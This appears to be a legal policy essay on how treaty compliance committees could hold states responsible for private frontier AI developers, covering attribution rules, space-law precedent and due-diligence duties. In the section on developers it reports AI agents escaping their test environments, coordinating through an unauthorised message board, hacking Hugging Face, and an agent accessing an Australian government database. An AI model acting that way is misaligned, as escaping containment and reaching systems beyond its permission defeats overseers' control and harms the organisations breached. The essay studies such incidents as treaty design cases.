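# State responsibility for private AI developers under state-facing compliance procedures

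## What compliance committees do, and why private AI developers are a hard case

A non-compliance procedure is a treaty's process for dealing with parties that fall behind on their obligations. A party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has bound itself to the treaty. When doubts arise about a party, its case goes to a compliance committee, a small body that determines whether there is a shortfall and then recommends or decides what should follow. A shortfall is any gap between what the treaty requires and what happened, whoever caused it. Environmental treaties made these procedures familiar. The best-known early example is the one under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

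Leaders of more than twenty countries now want tighter control of the most capable AI models. A committee of this kind is an obvious way to check that governments keep any promises they make, though no AI treaty has one yet. But compliance committees hear cases about states, and private companies build most of these models. If a company skips a safety test that a treaty requires, the committee can hold only its government to account. Someone must then decide what that government owed the other parties and what it must do about a company it does not own or run.

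### How a case runs

Such procedures exist for endangered species, hazardous waste, mercury, traded pesticides and the climate, and Voigt and Foster (2024), in *Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts*, find similar ones in trade, finance, disarmament and cultural heritage law. Unlike in court, nobody has to sue, the proceedings are mostly not adversarial, the outcome is usually not legally binding, punishment is rare, and follow-up can be long. The procedures also tend to be quicker and cheaper than litigation.

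Under the Montreal Protocol, a case usually starts with a party's annual report of how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, compares the figures with the party's limits and asks for an explanation if they are too high. If the answer does not settle the matter, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member parties. The government concerned can explain itself to the committee but cannot help draft the recommendation. The committee typically proposes a plan with yearly targets, and the Meeting of the Parties, where every party has a seat, turns the plan into a decision. Another party can also open a case, as can a government that knows it is about to miss a limit. Russia and four other eastern European countries reported themselves in this way in 1995, months before the deadline for ending production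 of the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

The two climate treaties that followed took the model in opposite directions.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the committee | Ten parties, elected for two years | Twenty individuals, half in a facilitative branch and half in an enforcement branch | Twelve individual experts |
| Who can open a case | The party itself, another party, the secretariat | The party itself, another party, expert teams that review national reports | The party itself; the committee, if a required plan or report is missing; the committee with the party's consent, if its reports are persistently inconsistent |
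| What the committee can do | Recommend a plan, assistance or a caution | Advise and assist (facilitative branch); declare non-compliance and impose consequences (enforcement branch) | Hold a dialogue, help the party find funds, recommend a plan, record facts such as a missing report |
| Who has the last word | The Meeting of the Parties | The enforcement branch, with a narrow appeal to the parties | The committee |
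| Heaviest consequence | Suspension of rights under the treaty | Loss of access to emissions trading; 1.3 tonnes off the next allowance for each excess tonne | A public finding of fact |

The Kyoto Protocol had the toughest committee of the three, but it did not hold Canada, the party most in need of enforcement, to its target. Canada's emissions were far above that target when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and the penalty was never applied. Since then, committees have moved towards help and dialogue, and Voigt and Foster describe recent environmental committees as losing their hard quality. Contributors to their book disagree about whether the softer kind works as well. Samuel White compares Britain's record under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court, with its record under a UN covenant that relies mainly on reports, and links the court to better results.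 Andreas von Staden finds that the legal status of a decision does not by itself determine whether states comply. Both studies concern human rights, so their findings apply only imperfectly to AI.

Voigt and Foster hypothesize that committees suit interests that many states share, where a ruling in a dispute between two of them would settle little. Preventing AI accidents that cross borders fits that description well. But governments also treat the AI models that could cause such accidents as a source of national advantage, which is an interest they do not share.

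### Non-compliance and state responsibility

State responsibility is the body of rules on when a state has committed an internationally wrongful act and what it must then do. The UN's International Law Commission set out the standard version in 2001. The conduct must count as the state's own (attribution) and breach an obligation that binds the state. Unless an accepted excuse such as force majeure applies, the state must then stop the conduct and repair the injury, with compensation if necessary.

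A compliance committee can set most of this aside because it decides whether a state's performance matches the treaty. It can find non-compliance even if no one has found the state legally responsible. In April 2008, the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch found that Greece's system for estimating its greenhouse gas emissions fell short of the rules, and it suspended Greece from emissions trading. The branch lifted the suspension that November, after Greece had repaired the system. No other state had to show that it had suffered harm, no tribunal ruled that Greece had committed a wrongful act, and Greece paid no compensation.

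On the prevailing view, the general law of state responsibility still applies alongside a treaty's compliance procedure, and a state may still go to court if some court has jurisdiction. Martti Koskenniemi, who had worked in Finland's foreign ministry when states negotiated the Montreal Protocol, suggested in a 1992 article that such procedures could replace the general law within their treaty, but later scholars have mostly not followed him. Because the general law still applies, governments may hesitate to admit a shortfall in order to get help, since opponents could treat this as an admission of breach. Drafters can reduce the problem with a clause saying that the committee's findings do not prejudice later legal proceedings. Such a clause would probably matter more in an AI treaty than it does for ozone, since an admission about a company's failed safeguards could support claims against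 the company as well as the state.

The separation also makes committees attractive where companies cause the problem. The Montreal Protocol's limits apply to a country's total production and consumption. The committee adds up the factories' output and compares the total with the limit, without having to decide whether a private firm's output was an act of the state. An AI treaty could copy this only for quantities that can be added up nationally, and computing power is the plausible candidate. A national total can't show whether companies tested a model before release or reported an incident. For those duties, the committee has to assess how hard the government tried to make the company comply, a standard lawyers call due diligence.

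### Who the developers are

Incidents reported in 2026 illustrate the kind of case the committee would handle. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

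If a treaty with a compliance committee like the Montreal Protocol's had covered such events, and the United States and Australia had been parties, Australia could have opened a case and the committee would have written to the US government. But OpenAI held the logs and the design of the test environment, and any lasting remedy would have required a change in how it runs its tests. The US government would have had to get the facts from the company before it could answer, and then find a legal power to order the change.

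The number of companies that could put a government in this position depends on how one defines the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates computing capacity for what it calls five of the world's top frontier developers, in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. All five belong to American companies, though DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

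Chinese developers are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists an October 2026 report on the country's "six leading AI firms". Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei and the better-known DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A fair working figure for late 2026 is five American developers, three of them in the lead, and about six Chinese ones, with many more Chinese companies behind them.

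There is much less room for argument about which countries lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page places the United States and China far ahead of all others. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The database covers only selected models and does not measure a country's full capabilities. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also build models, but neither is among Epoch's five.

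The tail of Chinese developers matters to anyone drafting a treaty. A frontier developer usually means a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, so which companies count depends on what "near" means. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest model with freely downloadable weights on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If "near" includes a lag of that length, China has many companies to supervise, while the United States has only a handful.

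A list of names in an annex would also go out of date quickly. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as Gul reports. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, took nearly a fifth of the traffic there within a year of its first release. A treaty would do better to define covered developers by the models they train than by name.

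### How different this is from pollution

The number of sources does not cleanly distinguish AI, which comes from a few developers, from the pollution that environmental committees handle by addressing states. Pollution comes from millions of sources, but the Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions to the producers of fossil fuels and cement, attributes over 70% of historical carbon dioxide emissions from those products to 78 corporate and state producers. Most of that carbon was emitted by the producers' customers, and many of the 78 are state-owned companies or states themselves. Still, negotiators could have drawn up a short list of companies to regulate, but they chose to count emissions by territory.

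Ozone is a closer and more encouraging parallel. The Montreal Protocol directly limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons, which a small number of chemical firms made. Governments passed the limits on to their manufacturers, and the protocol's compliance committee dealt with governments. Having few firms made the task easier, if anything, because each government had few factories to watch. The small number of AI developers is therefore not in itself a reason to think that a state-facing committee must fail for AI. Other differences between the two cases weaken the comparison more.

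One difference is how much the product matters to the firm. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. They were a small part of its business, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. For OpenAI and Anthropic, frontier models are the business. OpenAI serves about a billion users and has committed roughly $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government that halts one of three leading firms also gives up a large share of its national lead, or fears that it will. China is less exposed, since Gul notes that it would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies made serious mistakes. The two governments that matter most would therefore bring quite different problems to a committee. Washington would lose a great deal by restraining any of its few companies, while Beijing could spare one more easily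 but has far more to supervise.

AI training is also harder for outsiders to observe than ozone-depleting chemicals, which pass through customs and which scientists can measure in the air. Even computing power, the easiest quantity in the field to count, is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch's 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. That range is too wide to support a national ceiling on training compute, so the committee would need the companies' own records. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A government might get usage records from those firms, but the inquiry would then cover more companies.

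Developers' secrecy can leave governments dependent on them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls AI laboratories "indispensable partners for states" because the ability to build new models and insight into their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly with them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN in September 2026 that countries must build their own capacity to audit models instead of relying on "a handful of private actors" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). An environment ministry can send an inspector with a meter to measure a chemical plant's emissions, but a government that wants to know whether a model can evade its safeguards may have to ask the company that trained it, and may also be buying security services from that company.

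This dependence also weakens the theory behind the softer committees. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty* that most failures to meet treaty obligations result from limited capacity or unclear rules, so a regime achieves more by helping states than by punishing them. George Downs and other political economists replied that this holds only where a treaty requires little of states, and that compliance needs enforcement where states have strong reasons to defect.

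When a poor country misses an ozone target, money and engineers can solve the problem. The United States and China have both, but they might not know what happens inside AI laboratories, and a committee with good technical staff could help with that. If the obstacle is instead that a government does not want to slow its own leading AI companies, the Paris model offers little beyond publicity, and Downs's argument is stronger.

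AI development also moves faster than treaty reporting. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have until the end of September to report the previous year's figures, so excess production in January can take 21 months to reach the secretariat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which is equivalent to a roughly twelvefold increase in 21 months. A committee that received reports on the same schedule would be reviewing the safeguards of models that the company had long since replaced. This delay matters much more for a duty to act on a particular model than for a duty such as having a licensing law, which changes slowly.

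### Where negotiations stand

The closest thing such a committee has to a mandate is a short political statement. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to look into founding an international institution that would write standards, enable verification and convene governments when models pass a given level of capability.

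The text does not address non-compliance. The signatories direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only a legislature or regulator can make a test mandatory. The institution in the third demand would convene states, but the text does not connect the two demands by giving states a duty to make their companies test.

The states that would carry most of that duty are also absent from the call. By the next day the number of signatories had risen to 21 countries, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. None of Epoch's five developers has its headquarters in a signatory country. A committee set up by these governments alone could examine how they regulate the use of foreign models on their territory, but none of the states under its review would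 be home to a leading developer. Britain, France and Japan were among the nine governments that, with nine companies, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, Government.nl) in November.

The American position leaves little room for a treaty body at present. Global Times reported that President Trump told the General Assembly his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. A day later, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against any drift towards global governance. China has been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

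The UN's own bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the General Assembly created in August 2025, are there to assess evidence and build agreement, as Stokel-Walker explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Even this limited role divides member states. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in talks on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), reported objections from the European Union as well as the United States. The Commission's president had signed the September call two months earlier, so supporting an international institution evidently does not mean supporting every UN text on AI.

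The arrangement that includes both home states, the United States and China, is much smaller. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal on AI incidents.

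## When a company's act counts as the state's own

If the United States and China expanded a deal on AI incidents into a treaty, the treaty might bar both parties from training a model above a certain size until independent testers had approved its safeguards. Companies would not be parties to the treaty, so a company's unapproved training run would breach this rule only if the rules of attribution made the run an act of its government.

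Under general international law, a company's act usually would not count as the state's own. In the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission rejected making a state answer for everything its citizens and companies do, though it accepted that this was possible in theory. It reasoned that a state should answer for what it does as an organisation, and that private people act on their own account. One of its examples is the 1923 murder in Greece of the head of an international commission marking the border with Albania. A panel of jurists consulted by the League of Nations said that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the criminals to justice. Greece could therefore be at fault for poor policing without the murder itself being an act of Greece.

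The same reasoning could mean that nobody breaches the rule on training runs, since the company is not bound by it and the state has not trained anything. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a similar gap in human rights law. It concludes that private developers have no obligation under that law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat, because the obligations fall on states.

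### Public bodies and public powers

The Commission's articles contain several exceptions, and the clearest covers the state's own organs. Under Article 4, whatever a ministry, parliament, court or police force does in its official capacity is an act of the state. A defence ministry that trained a model itself would fall under this rule, even if its officials had disobeyed the government's instructions.

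Article 4 also covers provincial governments and the governments of states in a federation. If California's regulators exempted a company from a test that the treaty required, the exemption would be an act of the United States, whether or not the federal government had the constitutional power to overrule them. International tribunals have applied this principle since the nineteenth century. A treaty can soften it with a federal clause, as the World Heritage Convention does, and American negotiators might well ask for one.

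Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under a specific law. The Commission's examples include security firms that run prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Only their use of those powers counts as the state's own act. If a railway company has its own police force, an arrest by that force is an act of the state, but the company's sale of a ticket is not.

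An AI company could fall under Article 5 if a law empowered it to certify other companies' models. Its certificates would then be acts of the state, even without proof that officials had influenced them. Its own training runs would remain private acts, even if it needed a licence to train, because the Commission distinguished giving a company public authority from permitting an activity as part of general regulation. The Commission also accepted that what counts as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions, so it is harder to say whether Article 5 would cover a laboratory with legal powers to run part of a country's cyber defences.

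### Instructions, direction and effective control

Article 8 applies to private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct at issue. Instructions are simple in principle, and most of the argument has been about how much control a state must have.

The leading case arose from the war in Nicaragua in the 1980s, when the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government. Nicaragua held the United States responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras. The International Court of Justice (1986) found that the United States had provided much of the main contra force's money, training, weapons and organisation. A former rebel leader stated that the CIA had chosen or approved the force's political leaders and general staff.

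The Court first asked whether the contras depended so completely on the United States that they amounted to an American organ. It found the evidence insufficient, noting among other things that the contras had reportedly kept fighting after American military aid ended in October 1984. It then asked whether the United States had controlled the conduct in question. Even a decisive role in choosing targets and planning whole operations would not be enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and it had not done so. The United States was still responsible for its own officials' acts, such as supplying the contras with a manual that advised "neutralizing" local judges.

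A committee of the US Congress had concluded that Washington could control the contras only by stopping its aid. The Court accepted that the contras' dependence gave the United States a potential for control, but it required proof that Washington had exercised that control. A government that could cancel an AI laboratory's contract, revoke its licence or cut off its supply of chips also has a potential for control. On the Court's reasoning, that power alone would not make the laboratory's training runs acts of the state.

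Bosnia and Herzegovina later asked the Court for an easier test in its case against Serbia over the massacre of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. It argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the Court should look at Serbia's control over the campaign as a whole. The International Court of Justice (2007) refused and required state instructions or effective control for each operation. It added that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

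The International Court of Justice also rejected a looser test that the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted in 1999. Under that test, "overall control" of an armed group was enough, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for and equipping it. The Court objected that this stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". One judge dissented, arguing that effective control was the wrong test for international crimes.

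Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that the Court still held Serbia responsible for breaking its own duty to prevent the genocide. That duty did not depend on attribution.

Both cases concerned armed groups, and a judge might adapt the test to a company with offices, contracts and minutes of its meetings. However, nothing in the judgments suggests a lower standard for companies, and the 2007 judgment rules out lowering it simply because AI is dangerous. A compliance committee would have to look at the particular training run and ask who decided to proceed without approval.

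### Conduct that a state adopts afterwards

A government can also become responsible for private conduct after the event. Under Article 11, conduct counts as the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the building. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue to pressure Washington, and other Iranian authorities followed his policy. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation from that point on as an act of Iran.

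According to the International Law Commission, a state does not adopt a company's conduct as its own merely by approving of it. A minister who congratulates a company on a powerful new model has not adopted the training run behind it. If the government learned that the run was unapproved, told the company to finish it and took the model for its own use, there would be a strong case that the state had adopted the run. This could happen with any developer, whatever its earlier relationship with the government.

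### Five developers, one training run

Five companies could carry out the same unapproved run, and the result would depend on what their governments had done beforehand.

| Developer | Public body or public powers (Articles 4 and 5) | Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Is the run an act of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private laboratory | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with a defence contract | No, unless a law gives it public powers that cover the run | Only over work that officials direct | Only if officials directed this run |
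| Laboratory whose release the government has delayed | No | Over the release, not the training | No |
| Laboratory that the government told to carry out the run | No | Yes, instructions | Yes |
| State-owned company | Not because of ownership alone | Only if the state used its ownership to bring about the run | Usually not |

The defence contract is the least predictable of these. If the ministry only buys access to a finished model, it is a customer. If it orders a new model and leaves the training to the company, the decision to skip the approval is probably still the company's. The Commission considered that a state which gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. The answer changes if officials set the size and timing of the run and supervise it day by day. Once the state has effective control, the run counts as its act even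 if the company ignored a particular order.

That last point would matter for an accident like the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026. If a defence ministry had been running the test, it could not have avoided attribution just by showing that it had told the company to keep the agents contained. If it had only commissioned the test, a committee would have to ask whether the escape was incidental to the work or clearly went beyond it.

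AI agents that a government deploys itself raise a separate question, because the 2001 articles refer to people and entities. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that refuse to breach a chosen treaty, recommends reading the articles so that the acts of such agents count as acts of the state that deploys them. It does not address agents that private companies deploy.

When a government delays the release of an AI model, as the US government did with some models in June 2026, the delay is an act of the state. The Commission noted that even informal guidance to companies is attributable to the state that gives it. But the power to hold back a finished model does not show that officials controlled its training. If officials later clear the model for release, the clearance is also an act of the state and could breach a treaty that forbids releasing untested models. A committee would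 do better to examine the clearance, which is recorded in government files, than to argue that the release was secretly the government's act.

The order to train is legally the easiest of the five cases but perhaps the hardest to prove. It does not matter that the company is private or that training models is not a traditional function of government. But the order would probably be classified, and many statements by politicians would not amount to an order. For example, a president who urges companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals has not told any of them to carry out a particular training run.

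State ownership does not by itself make a company's act the state's own. International law treats a company as separate from its shareholders, including a government, unless the company is a device for fraud or evasion. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's takeover of property to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the takeover. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. Baetens (2021) asks whether countries could use state-owned enterprises to get around their obligations. A committee could address that risk by asking for board minutes and ministry correspondence about the run, since the size of the government's stake would show little about whether the government directed it.

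Under these rules, a government may be responsible for a dangerous training run if it puts its own safety officers in charge, but not if it never asks about the run. A treaty that relied on the general rules alone would therefore discourage the close supervision that AI seems to need.

### Attribution by treaty

States can agree on a different rule. Under Article 55, the Commission's articles give way to special rules of international law, and the commentary accepts that a state may answer for private conduct if it has specifically undertaken to. Few treaties do this. Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, looked for special rules in the law of armed conflict, the law on the use of force and European human rights law. He found them rare and always controversial. If they must be "clearly expressed", as the International Court of Justice insisted,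 there may be none in those fields.

Space law has the best-known candidate for a rule that treats a company's act as the state's own. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a non-governmental entity carries them out. States must also ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and the "appropriate" state must authorize private space activities and supervise them continuously.

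The text was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve outer space for states, and the United States wanted to allow companies too. They agreed to allow companies but make states responsible for them. Two NASA lawyers wrote in 1967 that the article came almost word for word from the Soviet draft and that the Americans readily accepted it, asking only for a small change in the term for private bodies.

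The usual reading of Article VI comes from the space lawyer Bin Cheng, who called the article "almost revolutionary". *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) sets out Cheng's argument. Many treaties oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, which normally requires only that states make an effort. Article VI contains such a duty, but the word "and" joins it to a separate statement that states are responsible for national activities. If "national activities" meant only what already counts as the state's conduct under the general rules, that statement would add nothing. Cheng concluded that the term covers any space activity the state has legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim, and that a private company's breach is therefore the state's own.

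Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, rejects this. He applies the standard rules of treaty interpretation and concludes that "national activities" means activities of the nation. On his reading, a private mission counts only if the general rules already attribute it to the state. Steven Bartz, another critic, points out that the word "national" is missing from the sentence on authorization and supervision. He infers that states only have to authorize and supervise private missions. If so, a purely private mission might not have to conform to the treaty at all, which matters because commercial providers now account for about 70% of launches.

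Most scholars side with Cheng. Stotler also cites state practice in Cheng's favour, such as New Zealand's requirement that its nationals hold licences for launches overseas. This evidence is limited, because a state that licenses companies broadly may only be carrying out its duty to authorize and supervise them. It would be much stronger evidence if a government accepted responsibility for a private breach despite having supervised the company properly. Stotler thinks both readings are legally defensible.

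In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the law professor Jack Wright Nelson argues that the choice of reading makes little difference to the outcome. A state may not authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. If it authorized an arms manufacturer to test weapons on the Moon, or failed to notice the test, it might well be responsible on either reading. That seems right for a government that approved the breach or was careless, but it does not hold for one that approved a lawful mission, supervised it well and was deceived by the company. That government would still be in breach on Cheng's reading but not on Schmeichel's. AI treaties would have to deal with the same situation, because developers know far more about their models than governments do.

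### Whether to copy the space rule for AI

The first argument for copying Article VI is that few companies are involved. The United States would be accepting responsibility for about five frontier developers, which is far less than accepting it for every factory or farm on its territory. The committee would also no longer have to examine contracts, orders and board minutes. It could make a finding once it knew that a company under the state's jurisdiction had carried out an unapproved run, so a government could no longer improve its position by staying ignorant.

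The size of the danger is another reason to make states answer for the gravest failures. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, argues that prohibitions on weaponized or uncontainable AI cannot depend on industry's self-restraint and that states will have to enforce most rules on AI. He proposes a different solution, an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, but his reasons also support holding states responsible for such failures. The Outer Space Treaty, to which the United States, Russia and China are all parties, provides a political precedent.

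But governments risked little by making that promise in 1967, because private companies were not yet launching their own rockets. Governments that signed an AI version today would know which companies they were answering for and how fast those companies were moving. The United States would take on the most responsibility, and its president has already rejected global control of AI. If a strict rule kept the United States from joining, it would protect nobody from American models. Training runs are also much easier to hide than rocket launches.

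Strict attribution also treats careful and careless governments alike. Suppose one government inspects its developers every week but a company deceives the inspectors, while another government has no AI law. If a company in each country carries out an unapproved run, both governments have breached the same rule. Supporters can reply that careful governments will have fewer breaches over time. But with so few companies and, hopefully, very few serious failures, luck could shape a country's record for years. The committee could respond more gently to the careful government, but would still have to find that government in breach.

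Attribution might even give companies more influence over the law. The legal scholar M. J. Durkee, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog, argues that if private missions count as national ones, a company can help make law for its state. When the company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, and the government stays silent, the government implicitly accepts the rule. If the same held for AI, a developer could announce that fine-tuning an old model does not count as training, act accordingly, and later cite its government's silence as support for that interpretation.

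Drafters who still want a treaty to attribute company acts to the state can limit which acts it covers. They should name those acts, such as starting a training run above the threshold or releasing an untested model, and avoid the phrase "national activities", which has caused half a century of argument. A party could then accept responsibility for the named acts without answering for everything else that a company with a billion users does.

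Negotiators could also confine the rule to the compliance procedure, with a clause such as "For the purposes of this procedure only, an unapproved training run by a developer under a party's jurisdiction counts as a shortfall of that party." As with private factories' output under the Montreal Protocol, the committee would not have to prove that the state controlled the developer, and its finding would not establish a wrongful act. Because the general attribution rules would stay as they are, the clause would also answer part of Milanovic's objection that these rules hold international law together and should rarely vary by subject. Such a clause seems a better first offer than a full copy of Article VI, at least for acts that a committee can identify without judging how hard the government tried to prevent them.

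## How to word the state's duty over its developers

Without a special attribution clause, an unapproved training run remains the company's act alone. The state may still have done wrong by letting it happen, and it would then answer for its own officials' failure to act, as in the Tehran embassy and Srebrenica cases.

The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some participants had argued that emissions by private firms are not acts of the state. The Court replied that this question does not arise, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate. A state may be responsible, for example, if it has not passed the laws needed to limit private emissions. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) calls the duty to regulate private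 actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

An AI treaty can therefore deal with private developers without a rule of attribution, as long as it gives governments a duty to control them. How much a government must do depends on how negotiators word that duty.

### Three ways to write it

If negotiators want no company to train a model above a certain size without approval, they could write that no such training "shall occur" in a party's jurisdiction. This wording creates an obligation of result, which means the state is in breach as soon as a company carries out the training, however hard officials tried to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's production limits work this way.

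Treaty drafters could instead write that each party "shall ensure" that developers do not train above the threshold without approval. International lawyers usually read this wording as an obligation of conduct, although it sounds just as strict. A state meets such an obligation by making the effort that due diligence requires, even if a company breaks the rule.

The third option is to give the state tasks of its own, such as passing a law, inspecting data centres and reporting violations. Lawyers call these direct obligations. Many of them are also obligations of result, but the government itself controls the result. For example, a company's secret activities do not affect whether a parliament has passed a law.

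The three wordings give different answers when a careful government is unlucky or a careless one is lucky.

| What happened | "No training shall occur" | "Shall ensure" | "Shall legislate and inspect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company deceives a careful government and trains above the threshold | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| A government never enforces its law, and a company trains above the threshold | Breach | Breach | Breach of the duty to inspect |
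| A government has no law, but no company has trained above the threshold | No breach | Disputed | Breach |

The case is disputed because international courts have not treated all duties of effort alike. In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Under that approach, a government without an AI law would not breach its duty until a company crossed the threshold. But in other fields the duty to control private activity includes a duty to have suitable laws, which a state can breach before anything goes wrong. Negotiators can avoid the argument by adding a separate duty to legislate.

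### What "ensure" requires

The most detailed reading of the word comes from deep-sea mining. A company may explore or mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, meaning the state vouches for the company and must supervise it. In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored an application by the company Nauru Ocean Resources. In 2010 Nauru warned that its liability for such a project could far exceed what it could pay, and proposed asking for a legal opinion. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

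The law of the sea gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules. The Chamber explained that this duty is needed because a treaty binds only those who have accepted it under international law, and a mining company exists under national law. The duty connects the treaty to the company by obliging the state to use its power over the company. An AI treaty would need to be connected to private developers in the same way.

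The Chamber then held that the state is not automatically liable if the company breaks the rules anyway, because the state does not have to secure compliance "in each and every case". The state must use adequate means, make the best possible efforts and "do the utmost" to get the company to comply.

The Chamber gave two main reasons for this reading. First, treaties often use "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to excuse it merely because private conduct is not its own. Second, the treaty's official French and Spanish texts use "veiller à" and "velar", verbs that suggest watching over something more than guaranteeing it. UN treaties usually have six official versions, so a negotiator who wants a guarantee in an AI treaty has to get it into all of them.

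The Chamber explained what effort involves by drawing on the International Court's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills*. Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court said that due diligence requires appropriate rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including monitoring private operators. A government that passed an AI law but never checked whether companies obeyed it would fail this test.

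The Chamber found similar guidance in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Under Article 3, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. Under the Commission's commentary, compliance depends on the state's own conduct, and the state need not guarantee that no harm will occur.

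The required effort also varies with the risk. The Chamber thought that riskier activities call for a more severe standard, and that prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than mining. By analogy, a government would have to watch a frontier training run more closely than the fine-tuning of a small model.

The standard can also rise as scientific or technological knowledge improves. This matters for AI because tests that were adequate for one generation of models may miss what the next can do, so a government that kept using the same tests could fall short of the standard.

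The Chamber held that due diligence includes a precautionary approach, so a state may not wait for scientific proof before acting. A sponsoring state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is incomplete.

Sponsoring states also have direct obligations, which they must meet whatever their companies do. The Chamber's examples include helping the International Seabed Authority control mining, carrying out environmental impact assessments and making sure that people can claim compensation for pollution damage. These obligations overlap with the duty to ensure. Meeting them counts towards due diligence, and the Chamber noted that most are worded as duties to ensure compliance with a specific rule.

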